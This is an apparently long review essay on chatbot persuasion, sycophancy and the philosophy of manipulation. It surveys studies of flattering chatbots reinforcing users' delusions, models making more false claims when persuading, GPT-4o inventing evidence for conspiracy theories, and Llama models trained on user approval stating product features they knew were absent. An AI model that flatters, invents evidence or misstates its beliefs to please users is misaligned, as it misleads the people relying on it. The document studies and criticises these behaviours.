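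People tend to choose agreement even after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and asked which they would like to continue with. The agreeable one was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

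### Chat logs of people with delusions

In all these experiments, people's views shifted by a point or two on a scale. Some users have reportedly had much more serious experiences, coming to believe that they had awakened a conscious machine or made a revolutionary discovery in physics. It would be unethical to cause such episodes on purpose, so researchers have to study the conversations afterwards.

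For *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) collected 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. Most participants came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. An AI model marked each message that seemed to endorse something impossible or wildly implausible. By this measure, the users endorsed delusions in 15% of their messages and the chatbots in 29% of theirs.

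The researchers wanted to know whether the chatbots merely echoed delusions that would have developed anyway. They fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades as the conversation continues. In the model, the user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages as well as their own. The model predicted the conversations much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user.

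A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but this effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started less than a quarter as strong but faded more slowly, so after about two turns it was the larger effect. The effect of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later messages lasted longest, taking two and a half turns to halve. It built up because the chatbot kept producing new delusional messages before the effect of the old ones had faded. On average, this buildup roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would be delusional. The chatbot's accumulated influence on the user raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about half.

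This last finding is surprising because most people who discuss the subject blame chatbots for copying their users. In Chandra's simulation, too, the chatbot responded only to the user's latest opinion. A real chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has called a user's theory a breakthrough, its next answer is based partly on that praise. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether they endorse one.

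The study can't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. One message may help to predict another because something else affects both. For example, a user who has barely slept for a week may write stranger messages about stranger subjects, and the chatbot's replies would become stranger too. The labels are also imperfect, since human raters agreed with the AI model on only about two-thirds of the user messages it marked as delusional.

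Logs from 19 people who sought help after a crisis also can't show how often such crises happen, because they include nobody who had similar conversations and came to no harm. Modest effects on typical adults over three weeks don't show that chatbots are safe for a person on the edge of psychosis. At least ten of the 19 people who sought help had mostly used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversations from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of those spirals.

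## How far can tailored messages change beliefs?

If persuaders succeed mainly by telling people what they already accept, they may not change beliefs much. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) that people are hard to fool, and that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns nearly always fail.

Mercier's argument starts from evolution. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that communication survives only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until they were better off not listening. Humans still listen to each other constantly, so they must be fairly good at sorting good information from bad.

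According to Mercier, people first compare a claim with what they already believe. Someone told that there is an elephant in her garden will doubt it, because it clashes with what she knows. Such a claim can still persuade her if it comes with a good argument or from someone she trusts. An advertisement usually has neither, so people mostly judge it by whether it fits what they already believe.

Mercier says that good evidence nearly always shifts people in the right direction, though not far enough. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, tested this on 1,000 Americans sceptical about climate change. Two-thirds of them read a news article about climate change, and the rest read about something unrelated. Other sceptics had predicted that such articles would backfire, and people worried about the climate had predicted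 no effect. The articles raised sceptics' concern by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but overall they did not change support for climate policies or donations.

### What a confirming message can still do

Comparing claims with existing beliefs protects people from strange falsehoods, but not from a false claim that matches a false belief. Mercier accepts this, but attributes the problem to the person's earlier mistake rather than to the communication. This seems too generous to the persuader. The woman with the cold was already wrong before she spoke to her colleague, but she was less sure then and might have looked the matter up.

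Mercier also argues that most popular false beliefs are *reflective*, meaning that people hold them sincerely but rarely act on them. People who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 generally don't behave as if a murderous agency might come after them for saying so. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents is much more likely to keep quiet. Since holding a reflective belief does people little harm, they have less reason to check it. But Mercier grants that such beliefs can seriously harm society when many people hold them. And people do act on their beliefs about antibiotics, by asking their doctors for prescriptions.

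A message can also change what people do by making them surer of something they already believe. In an invented example, 100 people think antibiotics cure colds. Sixty of them are 70% sure and forty are 90% sure. They will ask a doctor for antibiotics only if they are at least 80% sure. They then read an article that agrees with them, and the sixty become 85% sure. A poll would find the same 100 believers before and after, but the number willing to ask for a prescription would rise from 40 to 100.

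### A market for justifications

In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2022) argues that people want to hold some beliefs for reasons other than their truth. A belief may be comforting, for example, or show loyalty to a group. But people can't believe something just because they would like to. No amount of money could make you believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need reasons that seem to support the belief, and finding good ones is hard work, so they pay for articles that tell them what they already think.

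When many people want to hold the same belief, others can make a living by supplying reasons for it. Williams compares this to food, which everyone eats but few people produce. Commentators compete to offer the best justifications, and their audiences reward them with money, attention or admiration. The audiences think they are getting the facts, and the commentators may think so too.

The justifications can be true, and they work only if the audience believes they are. A skilled producer can use only accurate facts, choosing the ones that help, as a defence lawyer does for a client. Williams cites research showing that newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more space to scandals about Republicans, and vice versa.

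Gentzkow and Shapiro's model explains why agreeable news appeals even to readers who care only about accuracy, so Williams needs evidence that some people want more than accuracy. He points out that partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which is odd if they only want the truth. He also notes that many Republican voters quickly accepted Donald Trump's new positions on trade and foreign policy, while right-wing media went on arguing that Democrats were a threat. Perhaps these voters weren't attached to their old views on trade but wanted to believe that their own side deserved to win.

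A third piece of evidence is weaker. People who accept a fact-checker's correction of a false claim that favoured their party don't support the party any less. Williams takes this to mean that the claim was only a justification. But someone with twenty reasons for supporting a party shouldn't change her mind much when she loses one. Williams calls his account speculative and says many of its claims need more research.

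If Williams is right, markets for justifications mainly keep people confident in beliefs that are likely to be wrong. Demand for justifications rises when a belief is threatened, so a new objection gives commentators a reason to produce an answer, which can reassure readers who were starting to have doubts. Williams mentions a survey from Bill Clinton's first term as president, when the American budget deficit more than halved. Republicans who were moderately well informed about politics were more mistaken about the deficit than those who knew least.

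A justification can also make it easier to act, because people usually have to defend what they do. Supporters of a war want reasons to think their side is in the right. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams gives the example of monarchs favouring priests and scholars who argued for the divine right of kings. Such arguments can help a ruler even if they convert no one, as long as they reassure the people who already obey him.

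*Belief*, a philosophical reply to Mercier and Williams, objects that they try to explain belief entirely by the mechanisms people use to guard or serve their own interests. It describes people as remarkably gullible, though able to reject claims that are implausible or come from a dubious source.

### Do personal details help?

Mercier's theory explains why advertisements fail, but it also implies that a persuader could do much better by giving each person a long argument and answering her objections. Until recently, this required a human persuader for each listener. A chatbot can do it for millions of people and tailor the argument to each of them.

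A persuader could tailor a message to the woman with the cold in several ways. If she has two children, he might use demographics and say that busy mothers have no time to be ill. If she has said that antibiotics cured her last winter, he could build on that stated belief. Or he could notice that she thinks she knows how antibiotics work, say "as you know, they kill germs", and let her wrongly conclude for herself that they will cure her cold.

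Researchers have mostly tested the first two. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to try to change people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the role of teachers' political opinions in schools (1,819 participants). One group read a generic message, and a second read one written for someone with their demographic and political characteristics. A third argued with the model for six turns. A fourth had a "motivational interview", in which the model offered no arguments and encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

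Opinions generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the customised message did no better than the generic one. The interview often had the weakest effect, and it had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. Drawing on what people already think may therefore not be enough if the persuader adds nothing new.

Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a small benefit from customising. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found one in a much larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The model tried to persuade each participant of a position chosen in advance, and participants rated their agreement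 with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

In the simplest form of personalisation, the model received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In others, the researchers also trained models on nine further details, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

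Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made a much bigger difference. It then moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values.

These results don't settle whether personalisation matters elsewhere. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and notes that most studies of AI persuasion deal with public policy and use American or British participants. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), those messages covered consumer marketing and health as well as politics. *Sensed but Not Told*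 (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, and another in which the effects of deceptive AI arguments varied with how much people knew about the topic.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 participants faced a fictional everyday task about which they had no prior knowledge or opinions. Some received advice framed around their interests and background. People who trusted the assistant more were more open to persuasion, but the personal framing didn't persuade people by increasing their trust. Participants were also more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even without personalisation.

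Neither Argyle nor Hackenburg gave the model a measure of what participants *thought* they knew. The written reasons in Hackenburg's experiments must sometimes have revealed it, but the researchers didn't ask the model to find and exploit gaps in people's knowledge. A persuader who did so might or might not gain more than half a point. Both teams also fixed the model's position in advance, so it could adapt its arguments to the participant but not its conclusion. A flatterer can change the conclusion too, as the agreeable chatbots did, so the small effect of personalisation doesn't show that pandering is weak.

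### More persuasive and less accurate

Persuading people with facts is respectable if the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive methods produced less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

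These percentages don't show how much the number of claims increased. When instructed to use facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. So a typical participant heard about 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate. She probably learned more true things, but she also heard about five times as many falsehoods, with nothing to indicate which claims were false.

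The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all conditions, conversations with more claims persuaded people more, but there was no sign that inaccurate claims gave an additional advantage. A model that has to produce 25 relevant claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones.

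The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personalisation. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average conversation. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to nearly seven.

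This is the best measurement so far of how much persuading people can differ from informing them. Participants also reported learning more in the kinds of conversation that persuaded them more, so their sense of knowing rose with the number of claims rather than the share that were true. But the experiments measured agreement with political opinions, many of which are neither true nor false, so they don't show that people ended up with worse opinions, only that they received worse information.

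The effects also faded. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial change. Much stronger models have appeared since, but size may matter less than how developers train them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive, less than half the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

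Elections gave similar results. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, but some of their claims were inaccurate. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

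### Conspiracy theories in both directions

A conspiracy theory is usually true or false, so it allows a more direct test. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that short conversations with an AI model substantially and lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Earlier attempts to change such beliefs had mostly failed, perhaps because few people can answer every detail of a believer's case from memory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended the result to newly emerging theories about the 2024 attempts to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 murder of Charlie Kirk.

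The same method can also make people believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The first three of the four experiments used GPT-4o.

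| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Clearly false claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the truth had no clear advantage on average. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was controlling people's behaviour with trails from aircraft. After GPT-4o gave invented evidence for this, the participant was 99% sure.

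Truth did have an advantage in some respects. With the safeguards removed, arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. Arguments against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for one had little effect on them. The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, but belief still rose by nearly five points, even though few of the claims were clearly false. As Williams would expect, accurate facts can support a false theory if they are suitably chosen.

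The results suggest that people can't reliably recognise a bad argument when they have no strong view of their own. They don't refute Mercier's claim that people reject what clashes with their beliefs, because these participants were undecided and the model didn't have to overcome a firm belief.

The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, is more optimistic about the finding by Hackenburg and Lin that AI persuades people with evidence rather than psychological tricks. He thinks this is good news because evidence ultimately has to fit reality. He expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, and those models to lose their power to persuade as a result.

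Costello's participants didn't react that way at first. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, those who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory gave the AI 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 among those who heard arguments against one. They also rated its arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative. Both groups considered it about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose slightly more among those who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37.

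Stafford could reply that the participants hadn't yet found out that the AI had misled them. When the researchers told them, and a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about aircraft trails ended at 10%. But the researchers knew who had heard false claims. Outside an experiment, someone who feels well informed after such a conversation may never hear a correction.

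## When does adapting to an audience become manipulation?

Most people would object to a chatbot that invents evidence for a conspiracy theory, as the one in Costello's experiments did. A speaker who invents nothing and only adapts to the listener is harder to judge, because honest speakers also adapt.

Suppose the woman with the cold talks to three people. A friend who teaches biology asks her about colds she got over without pills, and uses her answers to make her doubt that antibiotics cured the others. A campaigner asks her to sign a petition to let pharmacies sell antibiotics without a prescription. He says that antibiotics have saved millions of lives and that she would no longer have to wait to see a doctor. Both statements are true, but he leaves out that antibiotics do nothing for colds and that overusing them helps resistant bacteria spread. A flatterer tells her that she is right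 about antibiotics, and would have said the same if she had called them useless.

All three start from what she believes, and philosophers disagree about which of them manipulate her. The question matters in medicine, for example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), medical ethicists widely hold that manipulating a patient invalidates the patient's consent, but they agree much less about what counts as manipulation.

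### Four definitions

One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. None of the three speakers does this. Even the flatterer relies on the woman's reasoning, because she takes his agreement as a sign that she is right, which would be sensible if he were a good judge. A looser definition could cover every influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulation. The encyclopedia also describes a subtler version by Massimo Renzo (2025), in which manipulators exploit people's ability to reason instead of bypassing it. This fits the campaigner well, because he depends on the woman to weigh his facts and draw a conclusion, and he has deliberately left out the most important ones.

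Other philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), describes online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting their weaknesses. By this standard, the campaigner manipulates the woman because she can't see what he has left out, and the flatterer manipulates her because she doesn't know that he agrees with everybody. The definition explains why it matters whether speakers are open about their methods. If the campaigner said he was giving only the arguments for his own side, he would be an ordinary advocate, like the prosecutor whose judge was no worse off for listening to him. But the teacher may also be manipulating the woman, by this definition, if she can't tell where his questions are leading.

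Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because it is sometimes obvious. In one example, an expert in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the companies are targeting her and why, yet she begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children. Klenk also considers a car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride. On the view that manipulation must be hidden, he stops manipulating her once she sees through him, so whether he is manipulating her depends on how alert she is. She might even seem partly to blame for not noticing. Defenders of the view could reply that *trying* to hide one's influence is enough, but this still wouldn't cover the advertisements.

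In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, as the manipulator sees them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it goes to something less relevant. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's definition the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. By this definition, the teacher isn't manipulating anyone, because he is trying to replace a false belief with a true one. The campaigner says nothing false, but if he thinks the facts he left out matter more than the ones he chose, he is manipulating the woman by misdirecting her attention. If he considers the omitted facts unimportant, he isn't manipulating her.

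The flatterer is a harder case for Noggle's account. If the flatterer thinks the woman is wrong, he is encouraging a belief he considers false. But he may never have wondered whether antibiotics work on colds, and then he isn't trying to give her a faulty belief. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) also describes manipulation as getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do, and the woman was already inclined to ask for antibiotics. Yet the flatterer's agreement may have made her sure enough to go to the doctor. Noggle's most recent version, from 2025, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. This may cover the flatterer better, since his agreement influences her only because she mistakes it for evidence.

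Klenk's definition of manipulation clearly includes the campaigner. It says that people manipulate someone if they want her to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons she may have for doing so. The teacher chose his questions because the answers would give the woman a reason to change her mind. The flatterer wants her to feel pleased, and doesn't care whether she has any reason to be. The campaigner's facts do give her some reasons, but he chose them because they win signatures, and he would have used a catchy tune if that had worked better. Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested lazy people and many manipulators plan with great care.

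This definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate young children when they don't bother to appeal to reasons, and suspects that this is often permissible. So even if the flatterer is manipulating the woman in Klenk's sense, we need a further argument to show that he is doing anything wrong.

| Manipulation is… | Teacher | Campaigner | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
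| Bypassing reason | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Perhaps, if she can't see where his questions lead | Yes, unless he admits that he is leaving things out | Yes, unless she knows that he agrees with everyone |
| Trying to cause a faulty state of mind | No | Yes, if he thinks the missing facts matter more | Only if he thinks she is wrong |
| Indifference to whether one reveals reasons | No | Yes, if he cares only about signatures | Yes |

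Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it is really a problem. In the flatterer's case, that feature is that his agreement doesn't depend on whether the woman is right.

### Indifference to the truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that this kind of indifference is the essence of bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and hides that he isn't particularly interested in whether it is true. What he says may well be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and is objectionable because of how it was made. If another patient told the flatterer, correctly, that antibiotics don't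 cure colds, he would agree with her too, and his agreement would also be bullshit.

*Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) explores a test for whether a speaker is guided by the truth. He isn't if he would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not he believed it. In the paper's example, a woman selling an umbrella tells a customer that it is always raining in Chicago, and she would have said so to make the sale whatever she believed about the weather. A flatterer who agrees with someone that antibiotics cure colds fails this test even if he sincerely believes it, because he would have agreed anyway.

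The campaigner passes if we apply the test to each sentence, assuming that he wouldn't have said antibiotics save lives if he had thought it false. But he would have tried to make the petition seem like a good idea whatever he knew about resistant bacteria. Checking a speaker's individual statements may therefore not reveal whether he cares about the truth of what he wants people to conclude.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a measurement for AI models. They estimated what a model believed from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what it told users. Their *bullshit index* is

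1 − |correlation between what the model believes and what it says|,

where the vertical bars mean that a minus sign is ignored. Suppose people ask a man whether each of 100 claims is true, and he believes 50 of them. If he is honest, he says "true" to those 50. If he is a consistent liar, he says "true" to the other 50. Both men score 0, because what they say depends entirely on what they believe. A flatterer might say "true" to the 60 claims that people hope are true, of which he believes 30. He is just as likely to endorse a claim he disbelieves as one he believes, so he scores 1.

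Liang and colleagues had Meta's small Llama models help shoppers choose products, before and after training the models to satisfy users. The researchers controlled what the model knew about a feature the shopper wanted. When one model knew that the product lacked the feature, it claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. After the training, the models had mostly stopped reporting the truth, though they didn't seem to have become much more confused about it.

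These models are old, and the researchers trained them specifically to produce immediate satisfaction. The experiment shows that such training can make a model's statements differ from its beliefs, but current assistants may behave differently. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that training on human preferences by design rewards qualities like fluency, helpfulness and tone regardless of truth. That claim is too strong, since the training also rewards accuracy when the people comparing answers check them.

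### Influence that nobody intended

A developer may not have wanted to create a flatterer, and it is debatable whether a chatbot can want anything. Even for humans, philosophers disagree about how much intention manipulation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

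Nguyen's *Hostile Epistemology* avoids the question by looking at surroundings instead of motives. Hostile epistemology studies how features of our surroundings, including other people and technologies, exploit weaknesses in our thinking. Nguyen is most interested in weaknesses that nobody can avoid, such as relying on a feeling of clarity. Surroundings can be hostile whether or not anyone intends it. People lay minefields on purpose, but thorns evolved because they protect the plant, and Mars is deadly to humans simply because our bodies don't suit it. Nguyen adds that junk food makers may have tried many recipes and kept whatever sold best, so they could end up exploiting people's weakness for sugar and salt without planning to.

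A chatbot trained on approval is shaped by what people like, much as junk food is. If the training reinforces whatever answers people prefer, the chatbot flatters people because they like it, even if no developer wanted this. Replacing the developers with kinder ones wouldn't help much if they rewarded the same answers.

The comparison also shows how a company can become responsible later. It may be surprised to learn that its chatbot flatters people, but if it then leaves the chatbot as it is because users keep coming back, it is at least reckless in Baron's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar proposal to count an algorithm as manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation.

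Requiring some kind of intention is reasonable, because otherwise a mirage might count as manipulating a thirsty traveller. People who complain of manipulation also usually mean that somebody has wronged them. But a user misled by a chatbot is no better off because nobody intended it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests concentrating on *non-accidental* influence, which includes influence by recommender systems and generative AI. This seems a better dividing line than intention because it separates a chatbot that flatters people from a mirage and leaves blame as a separate question.

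### Does it matter whether the belief is true?

Manipulation might seem acceptable if it led people to the truth. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses an argument of this kind by the philosopher Stephen John. A policymaker might ignore an honest but complicated estimate of how climate change will affect the ice sheets. John thinks a scientist may then be justified in giving a single figure that is more precise than the evidence allows, if this leads the policymaker to a well-established conclusion.

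McKenna replies that this might be acceptable when the stakes are as high as they are with climate change, but not as a general rule. It could also backfire. People who reject established science often suspect scientists of hiding things to serve their own interests, and discovering that a scientist had done so would seem to prove them right.

Adapting to an audience doesn't require dishonesty, however. McKenna defends presenting climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for businesses to innovate. This framing can remove an obstacle to considering the evidence. If the evidence then convinces them, they have changed their minds rationally. The biology teacher does much the same for the woman.

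But a teacher who gives good arguments can still act wrongly. McKenna borrows an example from George Tsai, in which a father bombards his daughter with reasons to go to law school instead of studying philosophy. His arguments may be good enough to make it rational for her to agree, but pressure from a parent makes it harder for her to think the decision through herself. A pupil could be in a similar position if her teacher also marks her exams.

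Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, distinguish the two by asking whether a message sufficiently engages people's ability to deliberate, and whether it works against their interest in having true beliefs. They don't require speakers to present both sides. A vaccination campaign can leave out an extremely low risk of blood clots, as long as what it says reflects the balance of the evidence. But a selection of true statements can still be propaganda. The campaigner's message probably is, because the facts he left out would change how the woman sees the petition.

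An outsider can apply this test more easily than the persuader can. The campaigner may sincerely believe that resistant bacteria matter as little to his case as the blood clots do to the case for vaccination.

In *Propaganda*, Wimberly argues that philosophers pay too much attention to flawed messages. Drawing on Edward Bernays, a twentieth-century pioneer of propaganda, Wimberly says that propagandists also try to create groups whose members will naturally do what the client wants. If the campaigner persuades the woman to join a patients' movement and she comes to see herself as part of it, she may start looking for arguments for the petition on her own, and then he won't need to mislead her again.

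### Can people consent to flattery?

Some people enjoy flattery, and it can seem condescending to protect them from it. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people free to make their own choices, and that a person who governs her own life wouldn't always object to it. Her main example is romance, which often involves a lot of manipulation. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen says that soothing someone's insecurities can count as manipulation, and that social life would go badly without such acts. Chatbot users might seem to agree, since the people Cheng and colleagues studied preferred flattering answers.

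But these people thought they were getting better advice, so they hadn't agreed to flattery. Someone who pays extra for a watch because she believes it is gold hasn't consented to buying a brass one, however much she likes it. Flattery may also be hard for a user to detect. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that sycophantic answers can be accurate, because an answer is sycophantic if it is meant to please. A user could therefore check every fact in an answer without noticing that the chatbot had selected those facts to suit her.

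People could give real consent by asking for encouragement, as someone might after a bad day at work. She would know that the praise wasn't an assessment of her work, though it might still cheer her up. But she wouldn't have agreed to hear falsehoods. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, describe sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between "social alignment" (roughly, getting on with the user) and "epistemic integrity" (being reliable about what is true). A user can want social alignment without giving up epistemic integrity, and Rathje's experiments suggest that a chatbot could provide both.

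She also can't consent on behalf of other people. If a chatbot tells her that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, her sister may never get an apology. If the woman with the cold takes antibiotics because the flatterer agreed with her, she helps resistant bacteria spread to strangers.

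## What helps people find out that they do not know?

The friend who teaches biology made the woman doubt her belief about antibiotics by asking her questions instead of telling her she was wrong. Plato's best-known example of this method is in the *Meno* (82–84), where Socrates questions a slave boy who has never learned geometry.

Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long, so its area is four square feet. He asks how long the sides would be if the area were twice as large. The boy thinks they would obviously be twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy finds that its area is sixteen square feet, not eight. Next he tries three feet, which gives nine. Then he swears that he doesn't know. (The answer is the square root of eight, or about 2.83 feet. After more questions, the boy sees that the diagonal of the first square has the right length.)

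Socrates asks the boy's master, Meno, whether they have done the boy any harm. Meno had complained earlier that Socrates numbs people like an electric ray. Meno had often spoken about virtue to large audiences, and very well, he thought, but after a few questions he couldn't even say what virtue was. Socrates replies that the boy, too, would happily have told large audiences that a square with twice the area needs sides twice as long, and that he would never have looked for the right answer while he thought he had it.

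The method works well here because the boy can check his answers by counting the squares, which he couldn't do for questions about virtue or the effects of a tax. A contradiction under questioning also shows only that someone's answers are inconsistent, not which of them is false, and a clever barrister can lead an honest witness into one. The boy could hardly refuse to go on, but free adults can, as one of Socrates's opponents does in the *Gorgias*.

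### Explaining how a policy works

People can also find out that they do not understand something by trying to explain it, as the participants who wrote about zips and locks did. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this with politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each participant then explained step by step how two of the policies work, in writing, and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, less than half the drop for household devices.

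Fernbach and colleagues also expected people to become more moderate. They measured how far each person's position was from the middle of the scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (as extreme as possible). Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Another 111 people gave their positions only after explaining, and their average was 1.19. This second group had no earlier answer to back down from, which suggests that the first group's average did not fall just because people felt obliged to back down after a poor explanation.

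In a second experiment with 112 people, some explained how the policies work and others listed reasons for their own position. Listing reasons didn't make people more moderate on average. A reason can be a value or something they have heard, such as "everyone deserves health care", so people can give one without knowing how the policy works. In a third experiment, participants could give a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among people who began with the strongest views, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

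Later studies have not replicated the effect on moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They preregistered these studies, fixing their methods and predictions before collecting data. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that among 5,139 people in Hong Kong, positions were more extreme when people explained the policies. The first experiment in Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo's *I Know That I Know Nothing*, with 296 people, did not support the idea that explaining policies makes people less prejudiced against those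 who disagree with them.

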